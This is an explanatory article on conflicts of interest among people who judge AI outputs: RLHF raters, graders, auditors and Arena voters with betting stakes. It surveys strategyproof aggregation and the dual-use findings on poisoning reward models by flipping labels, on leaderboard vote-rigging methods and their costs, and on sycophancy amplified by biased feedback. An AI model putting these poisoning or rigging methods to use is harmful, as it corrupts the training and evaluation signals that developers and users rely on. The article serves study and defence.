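# Conflicts of interest among the people who judge AI feedback and evaluations

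## Where human verdicts enter AI development, and what makes a judge interested

Developers rely partly on human verdicts to train and test AI systems. People decide which of two answers is better, whether an attack on a model succeeded, whether a model is safe enough, and who won a debate. An adjudicator is any person whose verdict helps to train, score or approve an AI system. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) observes that training methods generally assume adjudicators report what they think. That assumption is less reliable when an adjudicator stands to gain or lose from the verdict.

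### A vote and a bet on the same leaderboard

Arena is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and the site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, anyone may vote as often as they like, but only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking.

Anyone with an account on a prediction market can also bet on the result by trading contracts that pay out if an event happens. Polymarket and Kalshi list monthly contracts on Arena's text leaderboard. Polymarket's contract pays on the company at the top, and Kalshi's pays on a named model. *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), published by DeFi Rate, a trade site that carries betting promotions, reports that Polymarket's volume on this question was $36.3 million for December 2025 and $4.2 million for October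 2026.

The exchanges restrict who may trade. Kalshi's *Source Agency Trading Prohibitions*, an undated list, excludes employees of the organisation whose data settle a contract, people with inside information, and anyone able to influence the outcome. Read literally, the last exclusion covers everyone with access to the Arena website, and it seems hard to enforce. The rules for a similar contract on Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* mention only employees and inside information.

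Arena's *How It Works* says the company passes some of the feedback to model developers. LMArena, as the site was then called, told users that their preferences had already changed how laboratories train models and which models they release. So a person who votes for a Google model to win a bet is also giving developers a false report of what users like.

### What each verdict decides

Preference comparisons reach furthest into a model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Asking a person about every answer that a model produces in training would cost too much, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the raters' choices, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how this reward model then scores outputs in the raters' place. If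 r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the usual assumption is that a rater prefers y to a rival answer y′ with probability

e^r(x, y) / (e^r(x, y) + e^r(x, y′)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Arena also uses for its rankings. An answer that scores one point higher than its rival should win about 73% of the time. The developer fits the reward model by finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable, then adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores. A single comparison therefore shifts the scores of many similar answers, including some that no person will read.

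*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as one part of the training that follows a language model's initial training on text. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer, such as by running code against tests. Human verdicts matter most for tasks where a program can't check the answer.

Developers and benchmark builders hire experts such as physicians, lawyers or programmers to grade answers, often against written criteria. In testing, these grades determine which answers count as correct and so affect the model's published score. In training, they can serve as the reward. Experts may also write the criteria, and their judgment then influences every later grade that a machine gives using those criteria.

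Red-teamers attack a model, for example by trying to get weapon-making instructions past its safeguards. Someone must then judge whether the attack worked, which can be hard to tell because the model may give half an answer, or a wrong one that looks right. The verdict determines whether the developer treats the safeguard as broken, and can affect whether the developer repairs it or delays a release.

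In outside safety evaluations, people judge a whole product or company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors with access to confidential material verify developers' safety and security claims and assess their practices against relevant standards. Users, investors, insurers and policymakers would rely on the result because they cannot inspect the material themselves. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends letting evaluators report insufficient evidence as a finding, not just pass or fail, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information.

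Debate judging is part of scalable oversight, a set of methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check unaided. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. Proponents hope that a person who could not have found the answer alone can still tell which side argued better. The verdict determines which answer is accepted and, in training, which debater receives the reward. It is difficult to review because debate is meant for questions that nobody can easily check independently.

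Finally, people vote to settle disputes over answers proposed to an oracle, a system that supplies a contract or program with an answer to a question about the world. Polymarket uses an oracle called UMA. Somebody proposes an answer and posts a bond, and the answer stands unless a challenger posts a bond against it in time. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote* says challengers typically have two hours and each bond is about $750. If the dispute goes to a vote, holders of UMA's token submit sealed votes and then reveal them, over about two days. The vote decides who gets paid, and where an AI system proposed the answer, it is also the human check on that answer.

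### Conflict of interest, error and disagreement

A judge has a conflict of interest when they have both discretion over a verdict and an outside interest in it, meaning something to gain or lose from the verdict itself, apart from their pay for judging. A shareholder who starts a computer-scored test has an interest but almost no discretion over the result. A grader with no ties to any developer has discretion, but no outside interest. A grader who owns shares in the developer has a conflict even if they mark every answer correctly.

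Removing a judge's discretion would remove the conflict of interest, but discretion is usually the reason for asking a person. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have more discretion, including the freedom to define their own metrics instead of validating a company's.

A bad verdict alone is not evidence of a conflict of interest. A rater may make a mistake, such as misreading the prompt, or a grader may lack the competence to follow a proof. Two raters may also disagree honestly because one prefers short answers and the other thorough ones.

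The model in Kleine Buening and colleagues defines part of this distinction precisely. Each rater i has a true parameter θᵢ*, a list of the weights the rater gives to features of an answer. An honest rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities for θᵢ*, so they include some random inconsistency. Honest disagreement means that raters have different true parameters. A rater misreports by choosing as if he or she had some other parameter, so that the trained model will be more to the rater's liking.

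A rater with unusual tastes and a rater pretending to have them can submit identical comparisons, so inspecting verdicts one at a time will seldom expose a conflict of interest. The difference matters more when many people's verdicts are combined, because random errors tend to cancel out while a shared interest biases verdicts in the same direction.

In this model, raters care about how the finished system behaves. By the definition above, almost every rater who will later use the system therefore has some outside interest in the verdict. This seems right, if slightly awkward. Most such interests are too small to matter, and we need a way to tell when one is large enough.

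### Where outside interests come from

A bet or a shareholding is the easiest interest to recognise, because it has a price. The person who holds it may have no other connection to AI. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a blog post from a security vendor, makes this point about leaderboards, where a trader can profit from a company's rise without working for it. The bet may also belong to someone other than the adjudicator. DL News saw chat logs in which an UMA tokenholder said that prominent Polymarket bettors frequently asked for votes in line with their bets.

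A more ordinary source of conflict is payment from a client. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines firms that sell training data to a developer and also evaluate that developer's models. Such a firm has a reason to build tests on which its client does well. Arena is in a related position because it supports itself by selling evaluations to businesses and AI laboratories, although the public casts the votes.

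Staff who evaluate their own employer's model have a stake in the company's success, because it pays their salary and they may hold its shares. Evaluators can also be influenced by where they might work next. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction.

Judges whose profession is threatened by AI have the opposite incentive, which is to grade harshly. When a developer hires a translator to grade machine translations, fair grades may help build a cheaper competitor to the translator, and harsh ones might slow it down. A form asking about financial holdings would miss this interest in a translator who owns no shares and has placed no bets.

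An adjudicator may also want to advance a cause. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of raters who misreport to reinforce narratives that favour their own views. Convictions are harder for others to check than shareholdings, which are recorded in an account. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* treats financial conflicts as manageable through disclosure and recusal, but regards political and ideological ones as harder to identify and contain.

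### When misreporting pays

Suppose an adjudicator thinks that a model should fail but would gain an amount b if it passed. If the other votes settle the matter anyway, a false vote earns nothing. It earns b only when it is pivotal, meaning that it changes the verdict. Write q for the chance of that, and the expected gain from a false vote is q times b. Against this stands L, the expected loss in pay, penalty or reputation from misreporting. Misreporting pays when

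q × b > L.

Suppose three graders decide by majority whether a model passes a safety test. One believes the model should fail but owns shares that will gain $200 if it passes. The other two vote independently, and each is equally likely to vote pass or fail, so they split half the time. The first grader's vote therefore has a 1/2 chance of deciding the result (q = 1/2), and the expected gain from a false vote is $100. The grader estimates a 5% chance that the developer will detect the false vote and withdraw $1,000 of future work, so the expected loss, L, is $50. The grader therefore expects to gain $50 overall by misreporting.

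The organisers could make the false vote unprofitable by checking enough grades to raise the chance of detection above 10%. They could also enlarge the panel, but the expected gain shrinks slowly as graders are added. With nine graders of the same kind, q is still about 0.27 and the expected gain about $55. The gain falls just below $50 with eleven.

A leaderboard looks much safer at first. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, the terms of its contract on Arena's top model, sets an accountability level of $25,000 per model for each trader. This is a threshold for the exchange to scrutinize a position, not necessarily a limit on its size. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before it lists a model, according to *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), so one vote will rarely change who is first. If b is $25,000 and the chance of changing the leader is one in 100,000, a false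 vote has an expected value of 25 cents. That is 1/400 of the grader's expected gain, although the bettor's interest is 125 times as large.

That comparison holds for one vote, but Arena lets people cast many. For someone who casts a batch, q is the chance that the whole batch changes the result, and L includes the cost of producing it. Castle gives the example of a campaign that raises the probability of a favourable outcome from 20% to 70%. Here q is 0.5, so a $25,000 interest would justify spending up to $12,500, including the expected cost of getting caught. The number of votes needed depends on the defences and how close the race is. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that roughly a thousand votes could alter a simulated leaderboard without bot protection.

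The inequality applies to people who know they are misreporting, but judgment can also be biased without any intent to deceive. An evaluator who would like a model to pass may look less hard for faults, find fewer, and sincerely report that there were few. A larger penalty for lying does little to prevent this, because the evaluator believes the report is true.

### Three ways of organising the judges

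A Schelling-point oracle pays voters for matching the final result. The hope is that everyone expects everyone else to vote truthfully, so that a lone false vote loses money and L goes up. Stake-weighted voting counts each vote in proportion to the tokens the voter has deposited. The system may take part of the deposit if the voter sides with the minority, but a wealthy voter can buy a higher q by depositing more. Recusal removes an adjudicator who has an outside interest in a case, which reduces that person's q to zero. It guards against unconscious bias as well as deliberate misreporting, but it requires somebody to know about the interest.

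## How one interested rater can change what a model learns

One rater's false choices can change the trained model a lot while shifting the fitted reward only a little. Suppose five raters judge many pairs of answers like A and B, and each honestly prefers A 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, so A's fitted reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If one rater instead picks B every time, A's share of the choices falls to 48% and B's fitted reward becomes higher by about 0.08.

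When training the model to earn a high reward, the developer adds a penalty for moving far from the starting model. If π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, the best balance of reward and penalty gives y a new probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Say the starting model gave A and B equally often and β is 0.1. With five honest raters, the trained model gives A about 98% of the time. With one false rater it gives A only 31% of the time. That rater changed 12% of the comparisons and reversed the model's usual answer.

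*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same process in sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with the user. Biased comparisons produce a biased reward, and training then amplifies the bias. Some developers instead use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits the language model directly to the comparisons without a reward model. DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, so a false comparison still pushes the model in the wrong direction.

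### One strategic rater among many

Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse this problem with k raters, each of whom compares n fixed pairs of answers. An answer's value to a rater is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the rater's true weight for it, and the developer must infer the weights from the comparisons. The developer wants the highest average value across raters, which economists call social welfare. A method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters do.

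Two existing methods fail this test. One maximises the average value across raters, and the other maximises the value for the worst-off rater. A small example shows why averaging fails. Suppose one rater cares only about detail and another only about clarity, each with a weight of 1. Answer A has half a unit of each feature, and answer B has three quarters of a unit of detail and no clarity. A has the higher total, 1 against 0.75, so the developer chooses it and the first rater gets 0.5. But if the first rater pretends to dislike clarity by reporting a weight of −1 for it, A's reported total drops to 0.5 and the developer chooses B. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

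The damage can be much larger when the dishonest rater exaggerates how much they value a feature that nobody else cares about. Suppose four raters care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1 each, and a fifth cares only about praise for a certain company, also with a weight of 1. Answer A has only 0.9999 units of accuracy. Answer B has no accuracy, 0.01 units of praise and 0.99995 units of tables. Nobody actually cares about tables, but the fifth rater claims to care only about them, with a weight of 4. The reported totals are then 3.9996 for A and 3.9998 for B, so the developer picks B. The true total falls from about 4 to 0.01, and the fifth rater gains only that 0.01. The loss becomes more extreme as the praise gets fainter, so the result can be almost arbitrarily bad.

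The example works only if the developer lets one rater claim as much weight as the other four combined. If the developer capped every weight at 1, A would win by about 4 to 1. But a cap would also reduce the influence of a rater who honestly cared four times as much as the others.

Raters can exaggerate their weights only through the choices they make. A rater with a weight of 0.5 on some feature picks the answer with one more unit of it 62% of the time, while a rater with a weight of 5 does so 99% of the time. Exaggerating therefore makes a rater look unusually consistent, and a quality check that removes inconsistent raters could give the exaggerator more influence. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), such filtering changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

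### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, which is 20% with five raters and 1% with a hundred. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because the limit applies even when the developer knows every reported weight exactly.

The proof turns elections into training problems. Each candidate becomes a possible answer to a single prompt, and each voter becomes a rater who values their favourite at 1, their second choice at just under 1 and everything else at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s, shows that a strategyproof voting rule without lotteries must either always follow the same voter or only ever choose between two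 fixed candidates.

Either way, the method does badly for some set of raters. Suppose it always follows rater 1, whose favourite answer is everyone else's last choice and whose second choice is everyone else's favourite. Rater 1's favourite has a total value of about 1, while the second choice would have been worth nearly k. If the method only picks between two fixed answers, both may be worthless to everybody. Drawing a rater by lot can also do badly. If every rater has a different favourite but all share the same second choice, the lottery pleases one person, when the shared second choice would have pleased nearly all of them.

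These cases were constructed to be bad, and real preferences may lead to smaller losses. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) studied the lottery using people's actual choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. They prove that, under their assumptions, its worst-case loss has no limit. Such large losses arise when a few people feel strongly about something that most people mildly oppose. That pattern did not appear in the four datasets, where the lottery lost only a limited part of the best achievable welfare. In the language-model data, which covered 2,387 annotators, it still left some people worse off than a model choosing at random would have.

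Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary RLHF, which pools all comparisons and ignores who made them, serves people as well on average as this lottery, in which the model answers each question by drawing a rater and copying that rater's choice. If raters always pick the answer they prefer, with no random inconsistency, they can't exaggerate how strong their preferences are, and pooled training is strategyproof.

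This result is compatible with Kleine Buening and colleagues' findings because the settings differ. Their counterexamples concern methods that work from each rater's separate weights, where a larger claim carries more influence. The result for pooled training covers choices between two answers, on questions like those used in training. When a model has to find the best of many answers, raters may again have a reason to misreport. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that RLHF in effect uses a Borda count, which ranks each option by how well it does against all the others. A rater can lower a strong rival's ranking by marking it below answers that the rater knows are worse.

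### Averages and medians

Suppose five raters' true weights on one feature, such as detail, are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The fifth rater wants more detail than the others do and reports 5.0 instead of 0.5. The average weight rises from 0.34 to 1.24, but the median, the middle value, stays at 0.3. A single fit to everyone's pooled comparisons gives a weight between the new average and the median, because a rater can do no more than pick the more detailed answer every time. The pooled figures below assume that each rater judges the same number of pairs and that the answers in each pair differ by one unit of detail.

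| Who reports 5.0 | Average weight | Pooled fit | Median weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.3 |
| The fifth rater | 1.24 | 0.66 | 0.3 |
| The third, fourth and fifth raters | 3.10 | 1.52 | 5.0 |

The fifth rater can't raise the median by misreporting, because that rater's honest report already lies above it. A higher report would leave the median unchanged, and a very low one could only lower it, which the rater doesn't want. Two dishonest raters out of five can't push the median outside the range of the three honest reports, but three can put it wherever they like. A developer could end up with such a majority by hiring most of its raters from one company, or by failing to notice that one person controls several accounts.

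Real answers have many features, and the obvious way to extend the median is to take it for each feature separately. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) reports that this stays strategyproof when each person has an ideal point and wants the result as close to it as possible. That doesn't cover raters who want the model to score well under their own weighting of the features, so the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues needs more than separate medians.

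In this method, called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, the developer first computes a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) for each rater, which is the set of feature weights that makes the rater's recorded choices most probable. The developer surrounds each estimate with a region of other plausible weights. For every combination of one plausible set of weights per rater, the developer takes the median weight of each feature. The developer then scores each possible policy (a way for the model to answer) by its worst result across those medians and keeps the policy whose worst result is best.

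The guarantee assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the developer can raise or lower each feature independently. The best policy then turns a feature fully up if its median weight is positive and fully down if it is negative. Because the policy depends only on the sign of each median, a rater gains nothing by exaggerating.

The second assumption fails in the many real comparisons that involve trade-offs. For example, a developer might have to choose between an accurate answer and a brief one. Three raters give accuracy weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4, and brevity weights of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3. The medians are 0.4 for accuracy and 0.5 for brevity, so the brief answer wins. The first rater prefers the accurate answer and can get it by claiming not to care about brevity, which lowers the median for brevity to 0.3. The accurate answer then wins, and total welfare, the sum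 of the raters' true weights for the chosen answer, falls from 1.7 to 1.3.

Even where the assumptions hold, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimated weights leave some room for manipulation. Leaving out logarithmic terms, what rater i can gain by misreporting is at most a constant times

κᵢ × √(d/n),

where d is the number of features and κᵢ is larger when the rater's comparisons reveal less about the policies that the developer might choose. Quadrupling the comparisons per rater halves this bound. The shortfall from the best possible welfare is at most a constant times

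√(d/k) + κ* × k × √(d/n),

where κ* measures the same kind of gap for the best policy alone. Adding raters shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. A developer that doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each to hold the second term steady, which makes eight times as many in total.

The first term also relies on the raters' median approaching their average as their number grows. This is reasonable when tastes are spread evenly around the average, but not when they are lopsided. If 60% of people have a weight of −0.1 on some feature and 40% have a weight of 1, the average is 0.34 and the median is −0.1. The method turns the feature down no matter how many raters the developer hires, even though turning it up would give higher average welfare. The published theorem seems to need a condition that excludes such populations, but it doesn't include one.

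### Honest reports of the wrong interest

Strategyproofness gets people to report their interests truthfully, but it does not remove an interest that should not count. Suppose a rater owns shares in a software company and earns money when an AI model recommends its products. In the formal model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, that gain is part of what the rater wants, so it belongs in the rater's true weights. A perfectly strategyproof method would lead the rater to report it accurately, and would then treat it like any other preference.

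The median gives no protection if enough raters have the same interest. Suppose five raters' weights on recommending the company would be −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0.1 if none of them owned shares. The median is −0.1, and the model should avoid the recommendation. If the first three raters own shares that add 0.5 to their weights, they honestly report 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, the median rises to 0.3, and the model starts recommending the company.

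Whether a rater's own wishes should count depends on the task. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. A rater may extend the designers' judgment to cases they have no time to decide, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as a representative of the public. Strategyproofness fits the representative role best, because the aim there is to learn what people want. A rater who judges whether a medical answer is true should set personal wishes aside, and even an accurate report of those wishes is useless to the developer. Even for representatives, Coyne's argument requires a random or representative sample of the population, so it doesn't apply to a panel full of one company's shareholders.

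### Payments, accuracy weights and robust training

Economists have a standard way to discourage misreporting, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment. Each participant pays for the loss their report causes the others. In the example of the two raters who cared about detail and clarity, if the first lies and gets answer B, the second loses 0.5, so the first has to pay 0.5. Answer B is worth 0.75 to the first rater, so lying leaves that rater with 0.25, less than the 0.5 an honest report would have brought with no payment.

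Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, extend such payments to a provider that trains one model for several parties with different preferences. They show that truthful reporting is then each party's best strategy. This might suit business customers. It is harder to apply to hired raters, who expect wages and not bills, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. VCG also does nothing about improper interests. A shareholder who would gain $1,000 from a verdict that costs the others $300 would pay the $300 and get the verdict. (Another family of payments, peer prediction, rewards raters whose reports correlate with those of their peers, as Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) describe in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*.)

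Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, avoid payments by giving more influence to accurate raters. Raters state how likely it is that people will prefer one answer. The developer releases the model, learns which answer customers really preferred, and multiplies each rater's influence by

1 − α × (average squared error).

With five raters and 100 rounds, the formula sets α at about 0.12. If customers prefer the first answer every time, a rater who keeps giving that outcome a 90% probability retains 99% of his or her influence after ten rounds, while one who keeps giving it 20% retains about 45%. Raters minimise their expected squared error by stating the probability they believe, so those who want influence should report honestly.

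The method assumes that the true preference becomes visible later and that raters care only about their influence over the whole series of rounds. A rater with a bet on next week's release may be willing to give up future influence, and could have spent months building that influence through honest ratings. How well a median rule works also depends on what raters are assumed to want. Hao and Duan assume that raters want the developer to use their own number, so under a median rule the raters all converge on a common number, which need not match what any of them believes.

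Often the correct answer never becomes known, so raters can't be checked against it. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing anonymous users answers from two models, one known to be better, and giving more weight to feedback from users who prefer the better model's answers. This should catch careless users, but it may miss a user with an outside interest, who can judge ordinary answers well and misreport only when that interest is involved.

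Developers can also accept that some labels will be false and limit the damage during training. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) considers an attacker who can alter up to a set fraction of the data. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) adds a correction to the Bradley-Terry formula for each comparison and assumes most corrections are zero. Neither approach requires the developer to know why a label is false.

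Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) address labels that an attacker has chosen to flip in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They calculate how far reversing each label would shift training, then discard the K comparisons with the largest possible effect, without trying to guess which labels are false. Their guarantee requires K to be at least the true number of flips. If a developer fears only one dishonest rater, the number of comparisons that rater labelled is a natural choice for K. A higher K protects against more raters but discards more honest comparisons.

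The tests used 160,000 comparisons, with 30% of the labels flipped, and measured the distance between the resulting model's answer probabilities and those of a model trained on clean labels. When the attacker flipped high-impact comparisons, discarding them cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. This attack suits the defence unusually well, because high-impact comparisons are the ones the defence discards. Against an attacker steering towards a chosen target, the distance was only 9.3% lower than with the same method without discarding (0.1176 against 0.1296). At lower flip rates, the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack. The main tests also used a simple model built on sentence features, so the guarantee does not yet extend to a full language model.

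### Experiments on language models

The evidence on strategic raters is mostly theoretical. Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments, and Hao and Duan generated their raters' preferences at random. Most experiments on language models have studied false or biased labels that the researchers introduced. None of the experiments described here gave human raters a financial interest in the result and measured how their choices changed.

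Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped labels at random in a standard set of human preferences and trained reward models on them. Flipping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap in reward between better and worse answers for a small model, while a larger model required about 33%. With 10% of labels flipped, the usual quality measure, the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook.

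Wu then compared flipping labels on clear cases with flipping them on close calls. With 30% of labels flipped, the smaller reward model changed its preference on 23% of pairs when the flips were on clear cases and 40% when they were on close calls, nearly as many as when half of all labels were flipped at random (44%). A dishonest rater is also harder to catch on close calls, since an honest one might have made the same choice. Asking raters to explain their choices may not help much. When Wu secretly swapped 50 raters' choices and asked them to justify the answer they had supposedly picked, the raters missed 91% of the swaps, and their justifications for those answers were as long as genuine ones.

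The damage carried over to the answers the reward models selected. Wu had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 answers and scored the choice with a reward model trained on clean labels. With half the labels flipped, the chosen answers were no better than answers picked at random, even though the corrupted reward model's own scores kept rising as it was given more answers. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that feedback from a single user could have a lasting effect on the behaviour of models with seven billion parameters.

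*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) comes closer to the case of a rater with a consistent bias. It simulated a rater who weighed correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently from an expert, and who agreed with the expert on about 73% of pairs. Influence functions estimate how much each training label affects a model's performance on a separate set of comparisons. A developer can use them to find labels that pull the reward model away from the expert's judgment. The expert's set had only 432 comparisons, against 8,218 for training. But the comparisons in that set must be unbiased, so the developer has to get them from someone with no outside interest in the result.

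## Raters, expert graders and leaderboard voters with something to gain

Developers usually buy labels from firms that recruit and instruct raters, rather than hiring raters individually. Such a firm can have an outside interest even if none of its raters does.

### Labeling firms owned by a customer's rival

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest labeling firms, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale also labeled data for Meta's competitors. Within days Reuters reported that Google, Scale's biggest customer, planned to leave, although it had intended to spend about $200 million with the firm that year. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had already begun phasing out its work with Scale before the deal. Scale said it remained independent and would protect its customers' data.

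The customers Reuters described were worried about leaks. A labeling firm sees a developer's prompts, its instructions to raters and sometimes answers from unreleased models, and a competitor could use these to infer what the developer is building. A leak would hurt the developer even if every label were correct. Confidentiality agreements and separate staff give some protection, and a customer who doesn't trust these safeguards can switch to another firm.

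The firm could also distort the labels it produces for a rival, which would damage the rival's model even if no secret leaked. It could, for example, assign its weakest raters to the project or check their work less often, and no rater would have to lie or even know. But it would risk losing business such as the $200 million Google had planned to spend. The reports on the Scale deal did not accuse the firm of falsifying labels. They establish a motive that customers took seriously, but they do not show that ownership has changed any raters' judgments.

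A customer can test for dishonest labels by secretly having two firms label some of the same comparisons. Suppose two honest firms would agree on 70% of them. If one firm reverses a random 10% of its labels, agreement falls to 66%. With 400 shared comparisons, random variation is typically about 2.3 percentage points, so it could explain the drop. With 2,000, it is about one point, so it would be an unlikely explanation. The customer would then need a third firm to find out which of the two was at fault.

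This test is weakest on close calls, where false labels also did the most damage in Wu's experiments. If two honest firms agree on only half of the close calls, one firm could reverse all its labels on them and agreement would still be about half.

A labeling firm that gets most of its revenue from one developer has an incentive to make its labels look good to that developer, even if the developer doesn't own it, and may pay raters for agreeing with each other. Scale also publishes its own leaderboards, which have ranked Meta's models alongside competitors', so Meta's shareholding gives Scale an interest in published scores as well as in training data.

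### Professionals who grade their own trade's work

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) compares AI models with professionals on work such as legal briefs and nursing care plans, across 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and produced their own versions of the work. Other members of the same occupation then compared a professional's version with a model's and chose the better one or called a tie. These graders had a reason to mark the models down because they were judging how well AI could do their own occupation's work.

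OpenAI's safeguard was to blind graders to who or what had produced each version. It's mildly reassuring that the best model in OpenAI's first results, from September 2025, was Claude Opus 4.1, made by its competitor Anthropic. Graders rated Claude's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2.

Blinding works by making it hard for graders to act on an interest. Suppose a model's work would win 60% of comparisons with human work if all graders were impartial, but a quarter of them vote against whatever they think a machine made. If labels identify the model's work, it wins only 45%. If those graders can only guess which work is the model's, it wins 57.5%. If they can recognise it 90% of the time, it wins 47.5%, so most of the benefit of blinding is lost.

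Experiments suggest that labels affect judgments. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people AI-made pictures randomly labelled as human or AI work. People rated the pictures labelled as AI work lower on measures including beauty and worth. In *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion*, Zhang and Gosline (2023) tested advertising and campaign texts. Knowing that a human expert had written a text raised its ratings, while knowing that AI had written it made little difference. Either effect would put a model at a disadvantage in a labelled comparison with human work. Most participants were not judging work from their own trade, so the experiments can't show whether people with a job to protect mark AI down further.

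Removing the label from AI text doesn't remove its style, though readers with little experience of AI text may not notice it. In *AI-generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry* (2024), Porter and Machery found that ordinary readers correctly identified whether a poem was by AI or a human slightly less often than chance. People who use chatbots a lot can do far better. When Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five such people to sort 300 articles into human and AI work, the majority verdict was wrong only once. Professionals who use AI every day may be good at both grading its work and recognising it.

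In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) came closest to testing professionals with a stake in the result. Readers with graduate training in creative writing compared unlabelled passages by people and by AI. They strongly preferred the human passages when the AI had only received a prompt, but preferred the AI's passages after the researchers had trained it on a particular author's books. Detection software flagged 97% of the AI passages produced by prompting alone and 3% of those produced after the extra training. The readers may simply have disliked clichés, which the extra training removed, or they may have recognised the AI's writing and marked it down. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations.

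Test designers could reduce the problem by putting all work into the same format before grading. They could also ask graders afterwards which version they thought was the machine's and see whether verdicts differ when the guess is right. A difference would not necessarily show bias, because a bad AI answer may both be easier to recognise and deserve a low grade.

### How votes on Arena become a ranking

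On Arena, blinding has to work against voters who choose their own prompts. The site puts its Bradley-Terry scores on a scale where a model that leads another by x points should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400)).

A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead only about 51%.

The scores depend on each other, so a vote can change the rank of a model that was not in the comparison. Suppose models A and B have never been compared with each other, but each has been compared with C 100 times. A won 60 of its comparisons and B won 62. If C's score is 0, A's is about 70 and B's is about 85. If someone then casts five false votes for C over B, B's score falls to about 64, and A moves ahead of B without any new votes on A.

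In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) used about 1.7 million historical votes covering 129 models to test how far an attacker could raise a chosen model's ranking. They simulated 20,000 new votes by the attacker. Voting only when the chosen model appeared raised it by about four places on average, while using every comparison raised it by about ten. The second method still raised the model by five or six places when it never appeared in the comparisons. Adding up to 100,000 honest votes from other users made little difference.

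Most of these gains were far from the top of the leaderboard. In several tests the target started around 92nd place, where many models have similar scores and a few points can move a model several places. The attacker also had to know which models had written the answers. When half the comparisons stayed anonymous, the gain fell from about eight places to between four and six.

### What first place costs

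The results at the top of the leaderboard matter more to a bettor. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimated how many votes an attacker would need to reach first place in an offline copy of the leaderboard that had no defences. The simulated attacker recognised the target model with 95% accuracy and voted only when that model seemed to be present, so most of the effort went into prompts that led to no vote.

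The researchers put the one-time cost of recognising the target at $440, and considered other costs minimal if the site had no defences. They estimated that if Arena accepted only new prompts, this would add about $2.20 per prompt. The last column below multiplies $2.20 by the number of prompts.

| Starting place | Votes to reach first | Prompts submitted | Cost if every prompt must be new |
|---|---|---|---|
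| Second | 696 | 45,000 | $99,000 |
| Third | 1,668 | 110,000 | $242,000 |
| Fourth | 1,880 | 120,000 | $264,000 |
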